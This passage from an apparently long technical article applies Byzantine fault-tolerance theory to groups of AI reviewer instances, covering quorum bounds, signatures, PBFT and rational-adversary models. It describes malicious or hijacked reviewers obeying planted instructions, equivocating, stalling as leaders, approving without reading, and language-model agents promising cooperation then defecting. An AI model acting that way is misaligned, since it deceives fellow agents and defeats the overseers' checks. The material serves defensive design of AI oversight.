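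The saving disappears if a deceitful instance can do anything worse than send conflicting messages. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli note that an instance that sends conflicting messages and then crashes is neither deceitful nor benign, so it has to count towards t. A company that classes a hijacked reviewer as deceitful is assuming that the attacker will only send conflicting messages.

The number of extra instances needed to tolerate each kind of fault also depends on the protocol. *Pod* (2025), which is designed to confirm transactions with as little delay as possible, requires n ≥ 5β + 3γ + 1 instances to tolerate β arbitrary faults and γ omission faults. Tolerating one of each therefore requires at least nine instances.

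### Where the failures of AI instances belong

A *timeout* is usually an omission or timing fault. It is a crash only if the instance never comes back. *GeoShield* (2025), a design for control systems spread over several regions, discards any message that misses its deadline and records an omission. It checks for wrong content only in messages that arrive on time.

Whether a refusal counts as an omission fault or an arbitrary one depends on the program around the model. If a reviewer declines to examine a change that contains attack code, and its program sends no verdict, the group loses one vote, which is an omission. But a poorly written program might search the reply for the word "approve", find it in "I cannot approve or reject this", and send the other reviewers a false approval.

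A *truncated reply* looks like an omission, but the classical model assumes that entire messages are lost. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, measured the difference by interfering with messages between language-model agents in more than 29,000 runs. They called a failure silent if the run continued without an immediate rejection or stop and later failed. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by partial messages were silent, compared with 26.3% of those caused by messages with altered meaning. No failures were silent when the final handoff of evidence was lost or missed its deadline. In one run, a verifying agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

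The same study found that when the final handoff failed to arrive, giving the evidence a second, direct path to the deciding agent raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points over a single chain of agents. This works for omissions because the deciding agent can trust the copy that does arrive.

Truncation can also happen before the model starts work. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) lists truncated prompts among the faults that occur between agent software and model providers. A reviewer that receives only the first half of a change may send a complete, well-formed approval, and the other instances cannot tell that it never received the rest.

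A *confident false answer* fits none of the milder fault classes, even when the instance has followed the protocol. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, call it an epistemic fault. They argue that it is not automatically deceitful, since the instance tells everyone the same thing, but that it is not automatically benign either, since several such answers can be enough to pass a bad decision. Treating it as arbitrary, as Lee and colleagues do, is safe but counts the instance toward the limit on malicious ones.

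A *planted instruction obeyed* is an arbitrary fault, because the attacker chooses what the instance says, even if the surrounding program prevents equivocation.

Designers can turn some arbitrary failures into omissions or crashes. If a program rejects any verdict that lacks an end marker or a required field, a truncated reply becomes an omission. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, went further and approximated a processor that fails only by stopping. To handle up to k failures, k + 1 processors run the same program and 2k + 1 storage processes compare the processors' writes. If the writes differ, the storage processes halt every copy of the program before any other processor can see the error.

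A company could similarly run each reviewer twice and withhold its verdict whenever the two copies disagree. But honest copies of a language model sometimes disagree by chance, so this would also discard some sound verdicts. Schneider's method also relies on the copies failing independently. If both copies read the same planted comment, both may obey it, and their matching approvals would pass the comparison.

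## How many malicious instances a group can outvote

To withstand f malicious instances that may lie in any way, a group generally needs at least 3f + 1 members. A group of four reviewers can withstand one malicious member, and a group of seven can withstand two. A simple majority of honest reviewers is not enough, because a malicious reviewer can not only cast a bad vote but also leave the honest reviewers with different records of how everyone voted.

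### Why three reviewers cannot withstand one liar

Recall that Lamport and colleagues require honest recipients to record the same verdict for each sender, and the verdict actually sent if the sender is honest. Suppose reviewer C sends its verdict to A and B over a synchronous network without signatures, and A and B then tell each other what they received. One of the three may be malicious, which gives these cases:

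| Malicious reviewer | C tells A | C tells B | B tells A that C said | A tells B that C said | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | approve | approve | reject | approve | A records "approve" |
| A | reject | reject | reject | approve | B records "reject" |
| C | approve | reject | reject | approve | A and B record the same verdict |

When C is malicious, A receives the same messages as when B is malicious, so A must record "approve". B likewise receives the same messages as when A is malicious, so B must record "reject". The two honest reviewers therefore record different verdicts.

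Lamport and colleagues warned readers to be very suspicious of such informal reasoning, having seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The table also leaves open whether further rounds of messages would help. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, gave an argument that covers any number of rounds. Take any protocol for three reviewers and start two copies of each reviewer's program. Copies A1, B1 and C1 favour approval, while A0, B0 and C0 favour rejection. Connect the six in a ring:

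A1 – B1 – C1 – A0 – B0 – C0 – (back to A1)

Each copy has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds, as in a real group of three. Now suppose the protocol withstands one malicious reviewer.

- A1 and B1 receive the messages they would receive in a group of three where both favour approval and a malicious C imitates the other four copies. Validity requires them to approve. The same reasoning applies to B1 and C1, with a malicious A, so C1 approves.
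- A0 and B0 must reject, because they could be in a group where both favour rejection and C is malicious.
- C1 and A0 could be in a group where B is malicious, so they must reach the same decision. But C1 approves and A0 rejects.

No protocol for three reviewers can therefore withstand one liar under these conditions.

Lamport and colleagues extended the result for three reviewers to larger groups by simulation. If a protocol let a group of six reviewers withstand two malicious members, three reviewers could run it by each playing two of the six. If one of the three were malicious, at most two of the six would be, so the protocol would still work. But three reviewers cannot withstand one malicious member, so no such protocol exists. The same argument rules out every group of 3f or fewer with f malicious members, apart from trivial cases.

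Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't help. Suppose three reviewers could agree on a release time to within ten minutes despite one liar. One reviewer could then send the other two 1:00 to mean "approve" or 2:00 to mean "reject". A recipient that settled on 1:10 or earlier would approve, and one that settled on 1:50 or later would reject. A recipient with a time in between would copy the other recipient's decision, or reject if both were undecided. Two honest recipients' times would be at most ten minutes apart, so they would always reach the same decision, which the ring argument rules out.

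### Why two quorums must share an honest member

The same bound follows from counting quorums. A quorum is a set of instances large enough for its joint approval to count as a decision. Under partial synchrony, a reviewer can't insist on more than n − f verdicts, and two sets of that size share at least n − 2f members, as in the derivation of 2f + 1 for crashes. Up to f of the shared members may be malicious and may support both of two conflicting decisions. To guarantee that at least one shared member is honest,

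n − 2f ≥ f + 1, so n ≥ 3f + 1.

If one of four reviewers is a liar, a quorum has three members. Any two quorums share at least two reviewers, at least one of whom is honest and will not support opposite decisions.

For larger groups with the same f, the quorum also has to grow. If q is the size of a quorum, two quorums share at least 2q − n members, so

q > (n + f)/2.

This gives a quorum of 2f + 1 when n is exactly 3f + 1, and a larger one when n is larger. deVadoss and Artzt give an example with five AI modules, one of which may be faulty, and suggest acting once three or four have signed off. The quorum has to be four, because with three, modules A, B and C could sign off on one action and C, D and E on another if C, the only module in both groups, is malicious.

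### Four reviewers and one liar, message by message

Lamport and colleagues also gave an algorithm that reaches the bound. Lamport credits the original version for four machines to Shostak and its generalisation to Pease. It assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that recipients know who sent them, and that recipients can detect a missing message. With four reviewers, it works as follows:

1. The sender sends its verdict to the other three.
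2. Each of the three tells the other two what it received.
3. Each takes the majority of its three reports, which are the verdict it received directly and the two its colleagues relayed. A missing report counts as "reject".

Suppose first that the sender, C, is malicious. It sends "approve" to A and D and "reject" to B. The others are honest and relay what they received.

| Recipient | Directly from C | Relayed by colleagues | Recorded verdict |
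|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve | B: reject; D: approve | approve |
| B | reject | A: approve; D: approve | approve |
| D | approve | A: approve; B: reject | approve |

All three hold the same set of reports, so they record the same verdict. C can choose the verdict but cannot make them record different ones. If C had sent nothing to D, D would have relayed the default "reject", and all three would have recorded "reject".

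Now suppose the sender, A, is honest and C lies as a relay. A sends "approve" to B, C and D, but C tells B and D that it received "reject".

| Recipient | Directly from A | Relayed by colleagues | Recorded verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | approve | C: reject; D: approve | approve |
| D | approve | B: approve; C: reject | approve |

C is outvoted in both cases. Without D, B would have had one "approve" and one "reject", and no way to tell whether A or C had lied.

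To hold a complete vote, the four reviewers run this exchange four times, with each acting as sender once. This takes 36 messages.

C's own vote can still tip a close decision. Lamport and colleagues accept this because it can happen only when the honest members are almost evenly divided, in which case they say neither decision could be called bad. Their argument is less reassuring in code review, where a reviewer who votes to reject may have found a real back door.

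The number of messages grows quickly as reviewers and liars are added. With seven reviewers and two liars, the algorithm needs three rounds and up to 156 messages for each sender's verdict. With ten reviewers and three liars, it needs four rounds and up to 3,609 messages. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong found algorithms whose message counts grow much more slowly. They also proved that, with up to f liars, no exchange of information can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds.

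### What signatures change

Digital signatures remove the ambiguity in the three-reviewer case because B can no longer forge a "reject" from C. They also block the ring argument, which requires a malicious reviewer to imitate its honest colleagues. If C signs two conflicting verdicts, A and B can compare them and both record a default such as "reject".

C can still exploit the deadline. It might stay silent at first, then send A a signed "approve" in the last round, when A has no time to forward it. A would record "approve" and B would record the default. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains how a protocol that Dolev and Strong published in 1983 prevents this by requiring more signatures on later messages:

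- In round k, a reviewer accepts a verdict only if it carries valid signatures from k different reviewers, starting with the sender.
- A reviewer that accepts a verdict adds its own signature and sends the verdict to everyone in the next round.
- After f + 1 rounds, a reviewer that has accepted exactly one verdict records it. Otherwise, it records the default.

An honest reviewer that accepts a verdict before the last round still has time to forward it. A verdict accepted in the last round carries f + 1 signatures, at least one of them from another honest reviewer that has already forwarded the verdict to everyone. In the example, C's late "approve" carries one signature when A requires two, so A ignores it. Reviewers need to forward at most two different verdicts from the same sender, since two are enough to make everyone choose the default.

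This protocol works for any f below n, but only for broadcasting one sender's verdict. If four of seven reviewers are malicious, the three honest ones will hold identical lists of verdicts, but most of those verdicts will come from malicious reviewers.

Suppose a group of n reviewers, up to f of them malicious, must reach a joint decision that matches the honest reviewers' view whenever they all agree. This requires n ≥ 2f + 1, even with signatures and a synchronous network. To see why, suppose that two of four reviewers may be malicious. A and B favour approval, C and D favour rejection, and all four follow the protocol. If C and D are malicious and only pretending to favour rejection, A and B must approve. If A and B are malicious and only pretending to favour approval, C and D must reject. If nobody is malicious, all four must reach the same decision. The messages are identical in all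 three cases, so honest reviewers can't tell the cases apart, and no protocol can meet all three requirements.

*Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* gives a randomized protocol that reaches this limit. The protocol finishes in an average of 10 rounds against a static adversary, and 16 against an adaptive one that reads the honest messages first. These averages do not grow with f.

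Signatures are also less useful to anyone who was absent during the vote. According to Decentralized Thoughts, the Dolev–Strong protocol fails for offline observers if half or more of the participants are malicious. A signature chain proves who signed a verdict, but not when the chain arrived. A deployment server that restarts after the vote therefore can't tell whether the reviewers received a chain in time.

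Dwork and colleagues proved that under partial synchrony, the group still needs 3f + 1 members even with signatures. Suppose that of three reviewers, A favours approval, B favours rejection, and C is malicious. C sends A a signed "approve" and otherwise behaves towards A like an honest reviewer who favours approval. C does the opposite with B. Meanwhile, the network delays all messages between A and B.

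To A, this looks the same as if B had crashed and both A and C favoured approval, so A must eventually approve. By the same reasoning, B must reject. When the delayed messages arrive, C's two signed verdicts prove that it lied, but A has already released the change.

### Hardware that prevents equivocation

The group needs the extra f members because a malicious instance can support two conflicting decisions. If it can't, two quorums need to share only one member, honest or not, and 2f + 1 instances are enough under partial synchrony.

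One way to achieve this is to give each instance a small trusted counter that the instance's software cannot alter. The counter assigns the next number to each outgoing message and signs the message and number together. It never signs two messages with the same number, and recipients process each sender's messages in numerical order. Suppose C sends A an "approve" with number 7. If C then tries to send B a "reject", the counter will number it 8. B will not process that message, or any later one from C, until it receives number 7, which is the same "approve" that A received.

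Bessani, Lung and Verissimo present two algorithms that need only 2f + 1 machines by using a simple trusted service. They say the service is straightforward to verify because it is simple, and that commercial trusted hardware can provide it. The adversary model must then assume that a malicious instance can do anything except tamper with its counter.

The following table gives the minimum group size for a joint decision that respects unanimous honest members.

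| Protection against lies | Synchronous network | Partially synchronous network |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond knowing who sent each message | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Signatures | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Signatures and a trusted counter | 2f + 1 | 2f + 1 |

The smaller group has less protection against honest mistakes. With four reviewers and a quorum of three, a malicious reviewer needs two honest reviewers to overlook a back door before the group approves it. With three reviewers, trusted counters and a quorum of two, the malicious reviewer needs only one. This makes little difference for ordinary servers, because honest machines all compute the same result, but honest AI reviewers regularly make mistakes.

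### When some instances cannot contact each other directly

The bounds so far assume that every instance can send messages directly to every other. In many AI systems, messages pass through intermediaries, which may be malicious too. The relevant measure is the network's *connectivity* κ, the smallest number of instances whose removal would cut some of the others off from one another. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, give the classical conditions for a network without signatures as

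n ≥ 3f + 1 and κ > 2f.

Suppose A can reach D only through B or C, one of which may be malicious. If B relays "approve" and C relays "reject", D cannot tell which of them altered A's verdict. With a third separate route, D can accept the majority verdict.

A larger group doesn't compensate for a poorly connected network. Ten reviewers in a ring have a connectivity of 2, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one malicious reviewer. If all messages go through one coordinating agent, the connectivity is 1, and a malicious coordinator can give each reviewer a different account of what the others said.

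Signatures help here too, because a malicious relay can withhold a signed verdict but cannot change it. Lamport and colleagues showed that, in a synchronous network, it is enough for every pair of honest instances to have a route through other honest instances. If the longest such route has d steps, verdicts may have to travel up to f + d steps in total. A single coordinator remains a weak point because it can stop forwarding messages.

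### PBFT and its performance under attack

The best-known practical protocol for arbitrary faults is Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, or PBFT, which Castro and Liskov published in 1999. It keeps 3f + 1 copies of a service, called replicas, in the same state by making them agree on the order of incoming requests. One replica acts as leader, and each request goes through three phases:

1. **Pre-prepare.** The leader gives the request a number and sends this proposal to the other replicas.
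2. **Prepare.** The replicas tell one another which proposal they received. A replica that sees 2f + 1 in agreement, including itself, holds a certificate. Because any two quorums share an honest replica, the same leader can't obtain certificates for two different requests with the same number.
3. **Commit.** Replicas announce that they hold a certificate, and each one carries out the request once 2f + 1 have done so.

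The commit phase protects the decision if the replicas later replace the leader. A new leader must collect reports from 2f + 1 replicas, at least one of which is honest and holds the certificate. The client (the program that made the request) accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have returned it, since at least one of them must be honest.

PBFT guarantees that requests eventually go through once the network is working well, but not how quickly. Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, measured how much damage one faulty participant could do. They tested PBFT; Zyzzyva, a faster successor; and Aardvark, their own more robust design. The figures are in requests per second.

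| System | No faults | One client sends malformed requests | Leader delays each proposal by 100 ms | One replica floods the others with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 61,710 | 0 | 1,097 | 251 |
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 0 | crash | 0 |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,667 | 37,903 | 11,706 |

The client attack exploits a shortcut in PBFT, which attaches a list of short authentication codes to each request instead of a signature. Each replica can check only its own code. The faulty client includes a valid code for the leader and invalid codes for everyone else, so the leader proposes the request, but the other replicas cannot verify it and eventually replace the leader. In theory, this should slow PBFT down without stopping it. In the test, the replicas kept replacing leaders and the experiment never finished.

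Clement and colleagues attribute the flooding results to the software they tested, and think that better separation of network traffic would help. The slow-leader result comes from a flaw in the protocol's design. A 100-millisecond delay cuts PBFT's throughput by 98% without triggering a change of leader. A faulty PBFT leader could also slow a single client, which completed 1.25 requests per second while the others averaged 1,446. In *Prime*, Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009) also found that faulty processors could severely slow some protocols without violating safety or liveness.

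Aardvark requires clients to sign their requests and gives each replica separate network connections to the others. It also changes leaders regularly and replaces any leader whose throughput falls too far below recent levels. These measures reduce its peak throughput by 37% compared with PBFT.

Throughput matters less for AI reviewers, because PBFT at its peak spends about 16 microseconds agreeing on a request, whereas an AI reviewer may spend minutes reading a change. The slow-leader attack may be more of a problem, because the time limit has to allow for slow honest work. If reviewers give their leader 30 minutes to assess a change, a malicious leader can take 29 minutes every time. It could also delay an urgent security fix while letting other changes through. Aardvark's throughput test would be harder to apply, since some changes take much longer to review than others.

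### The argument for using these protocols with AI

deVadoss and Artzt proposed in April 2025 that designers should apply this theory to AI safety. Instead of trying to make one model completely reliable, a designer would run 3f + 1 AI modules on the same input and act only when a quorum agreed. The modules could vote directly, or one could propose an output for the others to validate through PBFT's three phases. A supervisor could restart or replace any module that the others often outvoted. deVadoss and Artzt consider protocols that tolerate only crashes insufficient, because an AI module might produce actively misleading output. They acknowledge that withstanding even one faulty module could require four times the computation.

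The argument rests on four premises:

1. At most f of the n instances are malicious, where n ≥ 3f + 1.
2. The other instances carry out the protocol.
3. Honest instances can recognise a valid value, or can tell whether their outputs match.
4. The instances have fixed identities, and messages between honest instances arrive.

If all four hold, the honest instances reach the same valid decision, whatever the malicious ones do.

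deVadoss and Artzt sometimes claim more than this. They write that agreement on a correct outcome is assured as long as most modules are correct. But three correct modules out of five are a majority, and five modules are too few to withstand two malicious ones. They also acknowledge elsewhere that modules with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision.

Every proof in this section depends on the limit set by Premise 1. deVadoss and Artzt recognise that the guarantee fails if a single flaw affects more than f modules, so they recommend modules with different designs and training data, ideally from different vendors. They point out that the Space Shuttle's four main computers all ran the same software, so a design error could have affected all of them. The backup computer ran independently written software.

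Premise 2 requires reviewers to be accurate as well as well-intentioned. In the four-reviewer exchange where C is the lying sender, suppose A is honest but mistakenly tells D that it received "reject" instead of "approve". D now has two reports of "reject" and records that verdict, while A and B record "approve". The group splits because it can withstand only one fault, and A's error is a second. Anand and Pappas found that groups of language-model agents could fail to agree even when n was at least 3f + 1.

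**Premise 3** is easy to satisfy, at least as far as matching goes, when the only outputs are "approve" and "reject", but harder when reviewers write free text. deVadoss and Artzt mention a simplified vote in which modules compare hashes, short fingerprints of their outputs. Two answers that differ by one comma have different hashes, so honest modules that agree in substance would appear to disagree. They also suggest reducing outputs to a common set of options, such as "brake" or "continue" for a car. Matching is then simple, but someone has to choose the options in advance, and a module still needs a way to judge whether another module's proposal is acceptable.

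**Premise 4** prevents an adversary from gaining votes by adding members. If the operator of one malicious reviewer in a group of four could register three more, the group would have four malicious members out of seven. The premise also covers the infrastructure between instances. Lamport and colleagues assumed fixed lines between processors, and noted that if messages pass through a switching network instead, its nodes can be faulty too. If AI instances communicate through a shared server, the designer must either trust that server or count it among the possible faults.

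## Rational adversaries and when incentives can be relied on

Most of the protocols described so far assume nothing about what malicious instances want. A *rational adversary* deviates from the protocol only when doing so raises its expected payoff, where a payoff is a number that expresses how much it values an outcome. A designer who knows the payoffs can ignore any attack that would leave the attacker worse off, and can write the rules so that more attacks would leave it worse off. The group may then withstand more malicious instances or decide faster, but its guarantees depend on an assumption about what the adversary wants.

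### Agreement when the adversary's preferences are known

*Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary* (Groce, Katz and colleagues, 2012) shows how much this premise helps. In its model, the network is synchronous and a static adversary controls up to f instances. The adversary ranks three possible outcomes. In code review, these are that the honest reviewers all approve, all reject, or split.

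Suppose the attacker would most like a split, would settle for approval, and likes rejection least. If each reviewer has a reliable way to announce one verdict to everybody, a very short protocol is enough:

1. Every reviewer announces its verdict.
2. If all the verdicts match, the group adopts that verdict. Otherwise, it rejects the change.

If the honest reviewers all favour approval, a malicious "reject" would cause the attacker's worst outcome, so the attacker's reviewers approve too. If the honest reviewers favour rejection or disagree, the group rejects whatever the attacker does. The protocol therefore works for any number of malicious reviewers. The classical argument that two malicious reviewers out of four are too many doesn't apply, because it assumes they pretend to favour rejection, which would hurt this attacker.

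Without reliable announcements, Groce and colleagues use an exchange that either delivers a sender's verdict to everyone or tells all the honest reviewers that it has failed, in which case they reject. Their results depend on exactly what the designer knows:

| What the designer knows | Joint decision | Recording one sender's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary's full ranking | Any f below n | Any f below n |
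| Only that it likes a split most | f below n/3 | f below n/3 |
| Only that it likes a split least | f below n/2 | Any f below n |

The middle row is no better than the classical one-third bound. An attacker that wants a split above all has a strong incentive to equivocate, and the designer doesn't know whether to threaten it with approval or rejection. If the attacker instead considers a split the worst outcome, it won't equivocate when doing so could cause one, so a majority vote works as long as most reviewers are honest.

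The definition of security is also rather weak. Groce and colleagues require only that some harmless strategy be at least as good for the adversary as any other, so an adversary that is indifferent between a harmless strategy and a harmful one could still choose the harmful one.

The short protocol requires unanimity, which gives every reviewer a veto, and it works only because this attacker does not want to use it. If the attacker instead wanted to keep a security fix off the servers, one malicious "reject" in a group of seven would block a fix that the other six favour. A classical protocol would let the same group withstand two malicious reviewers.

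A wrong guess about payoffs can do less damage than this. Yamashita and Yasunaga study a "timid" adversary, which wants to attack a broadcast but prefers not to be detected. Their deterministic protocol takes 5 rounds against such an adversary, for any f below n. If the adversary doesn't mind detection, the protocol still works but may take up to f + 5 rounds. With 20 malicious instances, the wrong guess would add at most 20 rounds.

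### Selfish members alongside malicious ones

Groce and colleagues assume that everyone outside the adversary's control follows the protocol. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues dropped that assumption in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005). They built a backup service in which people, such as 500 students in a dormitory, store copies of their files on one another's computers. Each student gains from the service but could save disk space and bandwidth by neglecting other people's files. Since everyone has a reason to deviate, the designer can't plausibly assume that only a few will.

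Their BAR model has three kinds of member:

- *Byzantine* members may do anything. They include members that collude and members whose payoffs the designer doesn't know.
- *Altruistic* members follow the protocol even when deviating would pay.
- *Rational* members deviate only if this raises their payoff, which the designer knows.

The service tolerates up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine members even if all the others are rational. It runs on a modified version of PBFT that needs 3f + 2 members instead of 3f + 1. When a member's request is late, the others may vote to abandon it. Because that member has an interest in manipulating the result, the protocol excludes that member from the vote and needs one extra member to compensate.

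Other changes remove opportunities to save effort. In PBFT, a lazy member could claim that a request never arrived instead of passing it on, and nobody could prove otherwise. Aiyer and colleagues made the message reporting a missing request as long as the longest possible request, so lying saves no bandwidth. Members also refuse to communicate with any member that owes them a message, and they require members that send messages at the wrong time to send extra ones as a penalty.

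Protocols without such measures can fail when members are selfish. In *A Theory of BAR Games*, Clement, Napper and colleagues show that the Dolev–Strong broadcast protocol is not a *Nash equilibrium*, so a member can gain by deviating while the others follow it. According to *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021), leading protocols that survive crashes by almost half the group cannot withstand even one rational member under partial synchrony.

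### Reviewers that approve without reading

Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, define what it means for rational members to have no reason to deviate when some of their colleagues are Byzantine. Let B be the set of Byzantine members. The rational members' strategies form a BAR Nash equilibrium if each rational member i chooses the strategy s that maximises

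min over all strategies of B of uᵢ(s, the strategies of B, everyone else's strategies),

where uᵢ is its payoff and the other members keep to their own strategies. In other words, each rational member prepares for the worst that the Byzantine members could do to it. Such equilibria exist in a large class of games, but one may hold only for particular numbers of Byzantine and rational members. Reynouard and colleagues call an equilibrium *globally stable* if it holds for all numbers up to stated limits.

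In some blockchains, members must check a proposed block of transactions before endorsing it. A member pays a cost c to check a proposal and earns a reward r if it endorses one that the group accepts. Everyone suffers a large loss if the group accepts an invalid proposal. When nearly all the others check properly, a member that endorses without checking saves c at almost no risk. Honest checking is therefore almost never an equilibrium in the standard protocol. Code review has the same free-rider problem.

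Fining members for endorsing invalid proposals helps, but not when invalid proposals are so rare that careless members hardly ever pay. Reynouard and colleagues therefore also plant invalid proposals on purpose. If the fine is x, it is enough to plant them with a probability above

(r + c)/x.

With a reward of 10, a checking cost of 1 and a fine of 1,000, this is 1.1%. With both measures, honest checking becomes globally stable, provided the Byzantine members are too few to block every decision. A company could similarly plant known bugs in the work its AI reviewers check, but the fines would have to fall on someone who wants to avoid paying them.

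### Coalitions

A Nash equilibrium rules out gains from deviating alone, but malicious AI instances may well act together. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, introduced a stronger requirement with two parts. A protocol is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k members can gain by deviating. It is *t-immune* if arbitrary deviations by up to t members leave nobody else worse off. A *(k,t)-robust* protocol also withstands both at once. Let C be a coalition of up to k members and T a separate set of up to t arbitrary ones. For every member i of C and every way in which C and T might deviate,

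uᵢ(only T deviates) ≥ uᵢ(both C and T deviate).

The coalition therefore gains nothing even if it knows what the members of T will do or has their help. In this version, no member of the coalition may gain. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues chose this strict condition partly because one member might hijack others, which would then deviate without benefiting.

Resilience doesn't imply immunity. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, a 2011 review by Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern, gives the example of a group of bargainers. If they all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is resilient because no coalition of any size can gain by leaving, but it isn't immune because a single irrational departure reduces the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0.

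The same review shows that (k,t)-robustness is often unattainable. Suppose sending a message lowers the sender's utility, however slightly, and the protocol begins with a message from A to B. If B is an arbitrary member that never communicates, A does better by sending nothing. Since A can gain by deviating for at least one possible behaviour of B, the protocol isn't even (1,1)-robust. This applies to AI instances too, since generating and reading messages takes computation.

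Aiyer and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming, as in a BAR Nash equilibrium, that rational members prepare for the worst case. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern think this assumption may be enough for many practical systems. But they warn that if the Byzantine members behave unexpectedly, following the protocol may be far from the best response, so rational members may have reason to abandon it.

### Adversaries that fear detection

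A designer may know little about an adversary's aims except that it doesn't want to be caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) considers companies and politicians who would cheat if they could get away with it but would not accept the embarrassment of exposure. In its protocols, honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the *deterrence factor*.

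In their basic protocol for two parties, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens one at random to check it. If one copy is faulty, the check finds it half the time, so the probability of detection, ε, is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. The simplest version takes about twice the work of a protocol that assumes nobody will deviate. The probability of detection holds for every adversary, but a reckless one may deviate anyway and succeed.

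Whether detection deters an adversary depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose the operator of each reviewer pays a deposit D, which it forfeits if the company detects cheating. Cheating brings a gain G if it goes undetected and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of detection, the expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − p)G − pD,

so cheating does not pay when pD > (1 − p)G. The deposit must therefore exceed G(1 − p)/p.

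| Gain G | Detection probability p | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.9 | $1,111 |
| $10,000 | 0.5 | $10,000 |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | $90,000 |
| $10,000 | 0.01 | $990,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.5 | $100,000 |

The required deposit is proportional to the gain and rises steeply as detection becomes less likely. If detection is impossible, no deposit is large enough.

If the attacker has already used a back door by the time the company finds it, the attacker keeps G and loses only D. The condition becomes pD > G, and at p = 0.9 the minimum deposit rises from $1,111 to $11,111. The deposit must also be larger if honest reviewers sometimes forfeit theirs by mistake. If this happens with probability q, and back doors are found before they are used, the deposit must satisfy (p − q)D > (1 − p)G. With G = $10,000, p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the minimum is $100,000, and an honest operator would expect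 to lose $1,000 per review. Few would take part unless each review paid more than that.

A deposit that is too small may do harm. Azouvi and Hicks, in *SoK: Tools for Game Theoretic Models of Security for Cryptocurrencies*, cite a study of a nursery that began fining parents who collected their children late. The parents treated the fine as the price of extra childcare and came even later, and they kept doing so after the nursery dropped the fine.

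### What payoff means for an AI instance

An AI instance normally has no money to lose, so the deposit must come from whoever operates it. Aiyer and colleagues also envisage sanctions, such as fines or social disgrace, against the owners of misbehaving machines. These sanctions require a trusted authority to control who joins and to link each machine to a real person or organisation. The model then represents the operator's payoff, which is reasonable if the operator decides how the instance behaves.

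Relying on the deposit is less reasonable if an attacker has hijacked the instance with planted text, because the attacker collects G while the innocent operator loses D. Raising the deposit gives the operator a stronger reason to protect its reviewer but doesn't deter the attacker. *Rational Protocol Design*, by Garay, Katz and colleagues, offers a more suitable model, in which the designer plays against an outside attacker instead of selfish participants. In code review, the relevant payoff would be the value of the back door to the attacker minus the cost of planting the text, which may be close to zero.

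Sanctions on an instance are weaker when it can be copied. Expelling a reviewer has little effect if its operator can start an identical one under a new name, and Mukherjee, Schmitt and their co-authors (2023) point out that it is hard to verify that an online identity is unique without a central authority. They discuss tying a user's credentials to digital coins, so that anyone who shares the credentials risks losing the coins. This discourages sharing, but the loss still falls on whoever owns the coins.

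An instance that restarts with an empty context doesn't remember earlier penalties, so those penalties can influence it only if someone tells it about them or uses them to train the model. Even then, a designer would need to know whether the instance cares about being expelled or shut down. An instance that shares an aim with its copies might accept expulsion if this helped the others succeed.

### Promises and betrayal among language-model agents

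A designer could try to give instances a payoff by stating it in the prompt. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (June 2026) tested agents whose prompts told them that their sole objective was to maximise their own score in a four-player Stag Hunt. In each of five rounds, every agent broadcasts one word and then chooses whether to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each scores 10 points, but if anyone hunts hare, those who hunt stag score 0. An agent that hunts hare always scores 3.

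The study ran 720 trials with six models: Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some trials, a simple program replaced one agent. The program always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare. The main results come from 20 trials per condition with the first four models.

| | No adversary | One adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which all four hunted stag | 77% | 0% |
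| Other agents' choices to hunt stag | 89% | 50% |
| Other agents' average score per round | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Adversary's score per round | – | 3.0 |

The 0% follows from the rules, since the adversary never hunts stag. The other agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 43% in the second, after seeing the betrayal. Mixtral and DeepSeek mostly switched to hare permanently. Qwen and Llama usually kept trying to cooperate and averaged 0.45 points per round, although hunting hare would have guaranteed them 3.

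The adversary scored twice as much as its victims, but much less than the 8.0 that agents averaged without an adversary. A version that hunted hare only half the time scored 2.64 against the other agents' 2.37, but the margins of error overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance.

An observer could not easily tell this adversary from a rational one. Hunting hare yields a safe 3 points, while hunting stag yields 10 only if the other three players also hunt stag, so stag has the higher expected score only when the probability of this exceeds 30%. After the first round, the probability was far lower, and an agent maximising its score would also have hunted hare. In the first round, the adversary gave up a likely 10 points, but a cautious agent, or one trying to beat its rivals, might have done the same. With a different set of models, GPT-4o hunted hare from the first round in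 8 of the 13 trials in which it was not the adversary. In one trial, it wrote that every player had signalled "stag" and then chose hare.

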